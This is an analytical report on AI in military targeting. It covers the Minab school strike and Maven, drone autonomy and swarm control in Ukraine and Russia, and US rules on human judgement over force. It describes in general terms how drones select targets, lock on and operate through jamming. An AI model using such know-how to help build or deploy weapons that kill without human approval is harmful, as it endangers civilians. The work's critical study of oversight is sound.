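- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

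The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States fired in that war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. The US government had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September, and President Trump had earlier blamed Iran.

American databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It adjoined a naval base and had once been part of the same compound. Press reports describe several chances to discover that it had changed:

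- Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the entrances to 2015 or early 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.
- An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database for targeting. The notes never reached the people who planned the strike.
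- The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.
- When the Defense Intelligence Agency's information on a target is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with newer imagery or data.
- Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Semafor points out that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer could have studied such a file for an hour and still approved it, even though searching for the location on Google Maps might have taken a minute.

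### Conflicting accounts of the cause

Most claims about what went wrong come from unnamed officials and other anonymous sources, who disagree on how far the software was involved.

| Who gave the account | What went wrong | The software's part |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven | Some users expected it to flag old or contradictory records |
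| Sources who spoke to CNN | Staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" | The target-development platform included such alerts |
| Semafor's sources | Human error | AI was not to blame |
| Palantir | Maven used data for which the company is not responsible | No evidence that the software was at fault |

The first two accounts describe almost opposite mistakes. If Bloomberg's officials are right, some people trusted Maven to warn them about old records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. That would be an omission error, like those Skitka's students made. If CNN's sources are right, the platform gave warnings and people ignored them to save time. Automation bias would not explain that, since following the software's advice would have led them to check the target.

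Both accounts could be true of different people, or of different programs in the same chain, but the remedies differ. Software that checks the age of each record would help if the first account is right. In the second account, the software already did something similar, and the problem was a command that let staff carry on without dealing with the warning.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", which does not rule out that Maven played a part. Maven may have worked as designed and still made an old record seem more credible by returning it as a recommended target. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that its absence caused the strike.

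It is also unclear whether the school would have been safe without Maven, because planners using paper files from the same databases could have chosen the same site. Maven might mainly have let planners prepare a very long list quickly, leaving less time to check each entry, but that is a guess about how they worked.

The Pentagon could clear up some of this by publishing its investigation. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress were demanding the results. Officials told Bloomberg in September that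 the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and committed a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission described a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case. A failure to verify the target would not prove that software was the cause, because people can fail to check a target on any kind of list.

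### More information and fewer staff

Supporters of these systems expect them to give people more information for each decision. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. With video, satellite images and written reports on one screen, a reviewer might notice that a report describes a barracks while the latest image shows a playground. This is much harder to notice when the two are in different programs.

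This works only if the program includes the information that contradicts the label. The analyst's notes on Minab were in a system that the targeting staff did not see. Apparent agreement may also come from a single mistake, as with the false track that Patriot batteries shared. For example, a map, a target file and a recommendation may all draw on the same old database entry.

The second benefit is that the work takes fewer people. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. A military could use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly or to produce more targets with the same staff. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use the systems to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

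As Maven spread, the Pentagon was cutting the staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm. Their number fell by about 90 per cent across the department over several years, to fewer than 20. There is no evidence that Maven caused these cuts. If each check took ten minutes, Central Command's former team of ten could have checked 1,000 targets in about two working days, while the one person left would have needed more than four weeks.

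### Whether target software reduces civilian deaths

The strongest moral argument for target software is that it could make strikes more precise. But a missile can hit exactly where its crew aimed, and software can correctly recognise a building, even when the record of the building's use is ten years out of date. Accurate aim and correct recognition would not have protected the school in Minab.

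Shabibi looked for signs of greater precision in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The investigation used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
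| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The rise in the number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, or 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths came from a higher average toll per strike.

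Shabibi reasonably concludes that no evidence shows that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied to strikes. This change alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rest.

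A gain in precision could be lost if the number of strikes rises. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an air force carry out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. Supporters would need separate evidence for any claim that the extra strikes shorten the war and save lives later. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", but the war was still going on in late November.

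A better case for the software is that it can search for reasons not to strike. Looking up a thousand sites on Google Maps is tedious for a reviewer, but a program can check every entry and repeat the search on the morning of the attack. Some targeting experts hope for such automatic checks, according to The Decoder, and Palantir's new feature has reportedly already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them. He added that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

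This seems the most promising use of AI in these systems, because a correct warning may save a school and a false alarm usually causes only a delay. It would still create a new risk, because reviewers might take the absence of a warning as proof that a site was safe to attack, even if it contained a school too new to appear on any map. Some Maven users reportedly expected warnings before any such feature existed, so they might rely on a real one even more. The screen could reduce this danger by showing what the software had checked and the date of the newest image, instead of only a green light.

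### When an approval counts as a decision

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but a person with the authority to refuse the strike may still have had no way of knowing that they should.

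A useful way to judge an approval is to ask what would have made the reviewer reject the target. The source who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would apparently have rejected a target only for being female. The source could also have rejected a man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter, but the check gave them no reason to do so. A reviewer of the Minab target who saw only the old record would similarly have had no reason to reject it, even with plenty of time.

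The officers in Gaza said they were not required to look at the evidence. The reviewers of the Minab target may have looked at all the evidence they had and found nothing wrong with it. More time might have helped the officers, but the reviewers needed newer information.

Defenders of quick approval can point out that commanders have always relied on work they could not check themselves. A general who approves 50 targets does not read every intercepted phone call, but people would still say the general made a decision. Asking each person in the chain to repeat all the earlier work would also waste time.

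This is a good objection to requiring the final approver to examine everything, but it assumes that someone else has done the examining. +972's sources said that nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind the targets Lavender selected. In the Minab case, some staff reportedly expected Maven to find problems in the records, while Palantir says that finding them was not its responsibility. The final approver may have wrongly believed that someone had already checked.

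A nominal approval can also lead to misplaced blame. The officer who pressed "approve" is easier to identify than the people who left two databases unconnected, cut the review team or demanded a thousand targets for the first day, although those people may have had more power to prevent the strike. An officer who knowingly skips an available check deserves some of the blame, but it would be unfair to treat one who never had access to the contrary evidence the same way.

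The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. A military could test whether they do by checking what they reject. If Lavender was wrong about one target in ten, a reviewer who approved all 180 targets they handled in an hour would have missed about 18 mistakes. With more accurate software, few rejections might mean there was little to reject, so the military would need to mix in some targets it already knew to be wrong and count how many the reviewers approved. It would have to remove those targets before anyone could strike them.

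## One operator for several drones in Ukraine

The people who approved targets in Gaza and Iran mostly worked from lists. In Ukraine, soldiers choose many targets from live drone video, and each drone usually needs its own pilot. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so its companies and defence ministry are trying to let one person handle several aircraft. The clearest reduction in pilots' work so far comes from automating the flight to the target and back, when the pilot has no target to judge.

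### Why one drone takes up to six people

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera, often straight into the target. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one FPV drone takes three to six people. A pilot flies the drone, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month.

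Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes outnumbered Ukrainian forces increasingly using machines to hold the front line, but those machines still need trained people. Richard Drake, in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, says training one operator takes three to four weeks, which comes to 30,000 to 40,000 weeks for 10,000 operators. He adds that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update requires more training. Pilots have also become prime targets. Even Russia, which has far more people than Ukraine, expects to need a million military and civilian drone specialists by 2030.

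Pilots spend much of their time flying to the target and back. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* gives the example of Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit whose heavy bomber drones attack targets 35 to 60 kilometres away, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. Route-planning software now lets one pilot manage up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

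If lining up takes three minutes, five bombers need 15 minutes of the pilot's attention during a round trip of about 53 minutes, or 28 per cent of the pilot's time. Adding a two-minute check of each target would raise this to about 45 per cent, still well below the 70 per cent at which performance fell in the studies of missile operators. So one pilot could run five bombers and check every target, provided the bombers arrive one at a time. If all five arrived together, the last would circle for 20 minutes.

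### What the operator decides at each step

Developers have automated drone strikes piece by piece, and the pieces leave different decisions to the operator.

| Step | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Marks possible targets in the video | Whether the object is a target and whether to attack it |
| Lock-on | Steers the drone to a target the pilot has chosen | Which target, and when to hand over control |
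| Flight without GPS | Finds the way when satellite navigation is jammed | Where the drone goes and what it attacks |
| Group control | Plans routes and divides tasks among the drones | Each target in some systems, perhaps only the search area in others |

Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. One version, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, helps pilots of interceptor drones find Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. It marks a Shahed from twice as far away as a person would see it, and the pilot decides whether to go after it. The system only suggests targets, and it works in a favourable setting, since a Shahed against open sky is much harder to confuse with something harmless than a van in a village is.

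With lock-on, the operator selects a target on the screen, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone through the final approach, when hills, buildings or jamming may cut the radio link. The operator is still in the loop, having approved the particular target, but may lose the chance to change their mind. A drone that locks on from 400 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second arrives 20 seconds later. If the link fails in that time and a civilian appears beside the target, nobody can call the drone off.

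The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, announced mass production of drones with this kind of guidance in September 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The Fourth Law expected most frontline drones to have something similar within six to nine months. In August 2026, its representative Maksym Savanevskyi was still arguing for adding lock-on to cheap existing drones, which suggests that many still lacked it. Savanevskyi, whose company sells the equipment, says it makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective.

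Russian claims about lock-on also warrant caution. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* quotes an operator of the Lancet attack drone as saying that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet strike on a naval drone thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

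Flight without GPS doesn't change who picks the target. Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian company, sells modules that let a small quadcopter fly itself to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and fly back, while the pilot only turns the camera. One person can then run several drones. The company's head, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the current demand for autonomy.

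An operator controlling a group of drones can also still approve each target. *Stronger together* describes Pasika, a Ukrainian system whose drones fly to an area and circle until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. An operator in the National Guard said it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. The drones were already overhead when the assault began, so the operator could respond quickly. This is one soldier's opinion, but it suggests a way to save time without shortening the operator's check of each target.

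### Twice as many cargo deliveries

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, is the most recent official account of group control. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator sees all of them in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month.

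These drones carried supplies, so in the final minutes the operator had to get a load to people who were expecting it, and a mistake would usually mean losing the load. In a strike, the operator would need those same minutes to work out who is in the trench. Staggered take-offs also spread out the work. If cargo drones arrive three minutes apart and each needs two minutes of manual control, nobody has to handle two at once. Strikes can't be reliably spaced this way because the operator doesn't control when enemy vehicles appear.

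The ministry does not give the number of drones per operator, the number of deliveries, or the number of aircraft the battalion had before and after. Extra drones or better weather could explain part of the increase. Still, supply flights are a sensible place to start, because an army can learn how many aircraft one person can manage before anyone's life depends on that person recognising a target.

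### Three drones over a trench

The best evidence on strike drones flown in groups concerns software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that his unit had used it in more than 100 operations, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The unit usually flew three drones, other units had flown up to eight, and tests had involved up to 25. In a common mission, one drone scouts a Russian trench and two others carry small bombs. The drones coordinate when to release the bombs and which one will do it.

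It is harder to establish whether a person approves the target. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried the Journal's report, describes an operator who gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted". If the operator gives that command after looking at what the scout has found, a person has approved the trench. If the operator gives it at the start, that person has approved only an area, and the software finds the target.

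*Stronger together* supports the first reading, since it describes the operator using the scout to find a target before the bombers engage. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) supports the other, since it describes the drones taking over after the operator's instructions and one of them then identifying the target. Only the first arrangement has a human in the loop, although the two would look identical from the trench.

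The officer said a mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of nine. That is still one person per drone for a group of three drones.

It is also unclear how common these missions are. Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that some writers say the technology is being tested and others say it is in regular use. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), published in August, concludes that neither Ukraine nor Russia has autonomous swarms on a large scale. It calls the hundreds of Shaheds in a Russian raid a salvo rather than a swarm because they mostly follow routes that people set in advance. Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) found clear progress that spring but nobody willing to predict when swarms would arrive.

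Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told reporters that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people.

### Russian drones without a radio link

Russia has gone further with the V2U, a strike drone that seems to give operators no chance to approve targets in flight. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone searches for and selects targets itself, and navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). Specialists found that the V2Us Ukraine recovered had a computer capable of running such software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. CSIS also reports that V2Us fly in groups and use visual markings to coordinate.

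Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, but others can check whether the radio is missing. CSIS calls the V2U "likely" fully autonomous in one report, but says in the other that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. The difference matters little for human approval, because the drone has no radio through which an operator could approve anything. CSIS found no sign in combat of the larger swarms that the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt had advertised since 2021.

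On 6 July 2026, a different Russian model, a small Molniya, killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that it had no human pilot. People had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, from the types of object it had learned to recognise. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and the drone's unencrypted computer, which they identified as an Nvidia product. Officials also showed reporters debris from two of Russia's AI-guided drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computers inside.

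Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The software's role in the deaths is less clear. People chose a petrol station in a city as the destination, and an operator who shared their aims would presumably have approved the strike. Approval can catch a machine's mistake only if the person giving it wants to spare civilians. A pilot might also have missed the wall, or hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

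### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming remains the strongest objection to suggestion-only designs, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive approval. CSIS calls dependence on this link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a constant contest in which operators look for brief gaps in the enemy's jamming. If every strike needs approval, an enemy can protect a position by jamming the area around it.

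This is a serious military disadvantage, but it takes the form of missed strikes. A suggestion-only drone that loses its link does nothing, which is safer for anyone standing near the target but more dangerous for soldiers the target goes on to attack. The number of strikes an army would lose depends on when the link fails, and the army can reduce that number in several ways without letting software choose the target.

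One way to deal with jamming is to use a control link that is harder to disrupt. Lasar's Group controls its bombers through Starlink satellite terminals, which make the bombers nearly immune to Russian electronic warfare, according to DroneXL (2026). A satellite terminal suits a heavy bomber better than a cheap FPV drone. Other pilots control their drones through fibre-optic cables, which have to stretch all the way to the target.

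Another option is to approve the target earlier. With lock-on, the pilot does this seconds before impact. For a fixed target such as a bridge, a commander can approve the strike before launch. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 40 of 100 flights, and the pilot has already locked on in half of those. Lock-on then allows 20 of the strikes to be completed, and only a drone choosing its own target could complete the other 20. Early approval is more likely to be out of date, as it was for the school in Minab, where the record of the target was years old.

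The drone can also leave the jammed area and send its request to the operator again. Sine Engineering's quadcopters already fly home without help, and DevDroid's ground robots cross short stretches without a link before the operator resumes control. The navigation software that lets a drone attack alone could also bring it back. The detour is more practical for a bomber than for an FPV drone with a nearly empty battery, and a moving target may be gone by the time the drone returns.

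Price is another reason to try these measures first. Chulyk estimates that an AI drone able to find and destroy targets in a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a night-flying FPV with a pilot and lock-on. Chulyk's company argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. That would more than justify the price, but it is a seller's estimate.

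### Approving an area instead of a target

The remaining option is to stop requiring human approval for each target. A commander decides where and for how long a drone may attack, and the software picks the target within those limits. The drone then meets the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

Drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that drones in a 2024 Ukrainian test had killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. According to dev.ua, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began searching for targets by themselves. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. His company has not repeated the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones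 Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. The drones sent back no video, so any evidence of what they hit must have come from elsewhere.

By the time those drones began searching, the commander's knowledge of the area was at least ten minutes old. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in that time, at least twice as far as the drones flew. This may matter little in a trench system that civilians left long ago, but on a road that people still use to escape the fighting, the boundary would not protect anyone who drove across it.

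A Swedish test in January 2026 had tighter limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that article, a small drone over a test range in Karlskoga found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but never had to take over.

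The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout, which explains how it works in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026):

1. A program on the drone looks for three types of vehicle (missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles) in each camera frame.
2. It estimates where each one is from its size in the picture and the drone's own position, and averages repeated sightings. Scaleout says the result was within one to two metres of the truth.
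3. A formula gives every sighting a score, based on things like the type of vehicle and the software's confidence, and the drone pursues the highest. If something with a better score appears, it can switch targets without asking.
4. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

Scaleout describes the mission as having no network connection, but according to InternetUA the link to the drone stayed up throughout. The test therefore showed that the drone could choose a target without help, but not what happens when jamming cuts the link. The standby pilot could presumably have stepped in, so the arrangement was closer to a human on the loop than to the Ukrainian test.

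The organisers could also draw a boundary easily on a closed test range, because they knew what was inside it. Scaleout reports the position error and processing speed, but no rate of false detections. The test does not show how the software would rank a farmer's lorry that looked like a missile launcher. An approval step is meant to catch errors such as mistaking one for the other.

Scaleout's parts can also run separately. The drone can search, rank what it finds and stop there, sending the list to a person whenever it has a link. The same software could therefore support a drone that only suggests targets where the link holds and an autonomous one where it fails. A unit could switch from one to the other by changing the settings, and heavy jamming would give it a strong reason to do so.

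Kramer reports a better argument for area approval from some experts, who say that a weapon that checks its target before striking may be safer than an artillery shell, which hits whatever is there. This is persuasive when the army would otherwise shell the same ground, but much less so when it would otherwise not attack at all. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement with its autonomous drones and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. But it proposes that US forces gain this experience in training and exercises, which they could do while still requiring approval in combat.

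### What the sellers measure

The Pentagon is running its own contest for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme on 13 January and announced progress on 19 November. Officials say the software reduces operators' workload. They will publish the results when the contest ends, so outsiders cannot yet check the size of that reduction or how many vehicles one person can manage.

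Manufacturers have made similar announcements, the most detailed of which concerns a live-fire demonstration in Florida on 13 January. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which relied on the company's press release, reports that one operator used Auterion's software to hit three targets at the same time with three armed drones. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* says the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. If so, one person can direct several drones and still decide whether to strike, at least when there are only three targets and the operator knows about them in advance.

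The Israeli company Aeronautics says it has also demonstrated several aircraft under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system with the same aim, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

| System | Aircraft per operator | Who made the claim | What they reported |
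|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Several | Defence ministry | Deliveries doubled in a month |
| Swarmer strike groups | Usually three, up to eight | An officer who used them | Three people per mission instead of nine |
| Auterion in Florida | Three | The manufacturer | Three targets hit |
| Scaleout in Sweden | One, with a standby pilot | The developer | Position error and processing speed |
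| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | A mixed fleet | The Pentagon | Lower workload, with no figures yet |

None of these accounts reports how often operators made errors, such as approving the wrong target or overlooking a civilian. Even OFFSET, which used a much larger swarm and put sensors on its commanders, measured workload but not mistakes. Operators can still make mistakes when their workload is low, as the delivery pilots did when they missed a change in the weather.

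Drake thinks the operator's job will become supervising the group and authorising its attacks, and recommends that armed forces judge such systems by operator workload, how quickly a group can take on a new task and how easily new drones fit in. A system could do well on all three even if its operator approved every suggestion, so buyers who rely on these measures may not ask for anything better. They could also hide some friendly vehicles and civilian cars among the targets in a demonstration, then count how many of these the same operator attacks with one drone, with three and with eight.

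## United States and United Nations rules on human judgement

Companies that sell one-operator drone systems have little reason to count their operators' mistakes unless a government requires it. The main rule for American weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires testing, training and understandable controls, but sets no limit on how many drones one person may supervise or how many targets that person may approve in an hour. In 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite, senators proposed stricter laws, and governments agreed at a UN conference to start developing international rules.

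### How Directive 3000.09 divides weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and point them out to the operator, so a drone that only suggests targets is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, though the directive then calls it operator-supervised.

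Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator does not have to approve each target individually. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack the tanks in it. A whole type of target, such as every tank of one model, is too broad to count as such a group.

The boundary is hard to apply once a targeted group moves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published while the rewrite was under way, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search area could exceed 300 square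 kilometres. The software would decide which vehicles in that area had belonged to the formation a person selected.

The directive does not ban any class of weapon either. Most autonomous weapons can go ahead if three senior officials approve them before formal development and three do so again before the forces use them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in urgent cases. Just Security takes the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive autonomous weapons, but the text only specifies who must approve them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether any have been authorised because Pentagon officials have said little in public about which weapons have passed the review, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The negotiated version of the 2025 defence bill called for an annual list of approved weapons to go to the defence committees in Congress.

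### What counts as appropriate judgement

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how forces use the weapon.

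The evidence on operators partly supports the case against a single limit for all drones. The number of vehicles one person could handle varied so much with the task that such a limit would be too strict for some missions and too lax for others. But the Pentagon could still make each programme state and test its own limit, which the directive does not require. The directive requires designers to make judgement possible, but not to show that an operator in the sixth hour of a shift, with three more requests waiting, is still exercising it.

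Testers could read such a duty into the general requirements. Weapons in both categories need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to use judgement, and the controls must make clear which actions belong to the person and which to the machine. The directive also defines a "failure" broadly enough to include human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". A test team could therefore count every wrong suggestion that an operator approved as a system failure. It could also conclude that the software and the aircraft work well without ever counting those approvals.

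### The exemption for drones that only suggest

The senior review is the closest the directive comes to testing person and machine together. Before the forces use a weapon, senior officials must verify that its controls, tactics and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems, such as missile interceptors, are exempt from this review.

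The exemption from review makes sense where the operator really selects the targets, since otherwise every guided bomb would need the approval of three senior officials. But a drone qualifies because it has an approval step, however badly that step works. A manufacturer can avoid the review by building a drone that requires approval for every strike, even if one person has to clear 180 requests an hour. If the manufacturer adds a mode in which the drone is meant to strike without approval, the whole system needs the review.

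Sometimes only procedure separates the two categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise targets and coordinate attacks. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to attack. A commander short of time could change such a procedure much faster than an engineer could redesign the drone. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category without a new review, but this safeguard depends on commanders following the rule under pressure.

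### The rewrite and the defence bill

Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September. In early December it was still unclear whether a new version existed, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

Liang links a wave of Senate bills that month to unease about the administration's other changes to military AI policy. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

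The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The House version covers many of the same issues but leaves more detail to the Pentagon. It would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

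The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on the House and Senate versions, which Congress still had to pass. The June draft is evidence of what senators wanted, but the committee's brief announcement does not list the provisions that survived, so the final law may differ from the draft.

### What the Senate bills would ask of operators

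The committee drew heavily on two bills. Senator Mark Kelly introduced one of them, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. It would require the Pentagon to record what the software selected and what the operator did, in enough detail to review the strike afterwards. Such records could settle disputes like the one over review times in Gaza. Operators would also take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, and could report a bad interface without fear of reprisal.

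Kelly's bill would also create a database of incidents, including cases in which software selected the wrong target but nobody attacked it. The database could show how often operators catch the software's mistakes, a figure missing from almost every account of these systems in use.

Its duty to supervise is weaker, because weapons must allow supervision only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A designer who leaves out the radio, as Russia's designers apparently did with the V2U, could argue that supervision is not appropriate for the design.

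The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, promises "continuous and rigorous human oversight" and sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment". The levels describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, and the bill does not specify how much judgement an operator must exercise at either level. For AI that is not itself a weapon, which could include targeting software such as Maven, the level depends on whether the software uses protected personal data and whether a failure would severely harm its mission. Under this test, software that proposed a school as a target might fall into the lower level if officials thought the mission as a whole had still succeeded.

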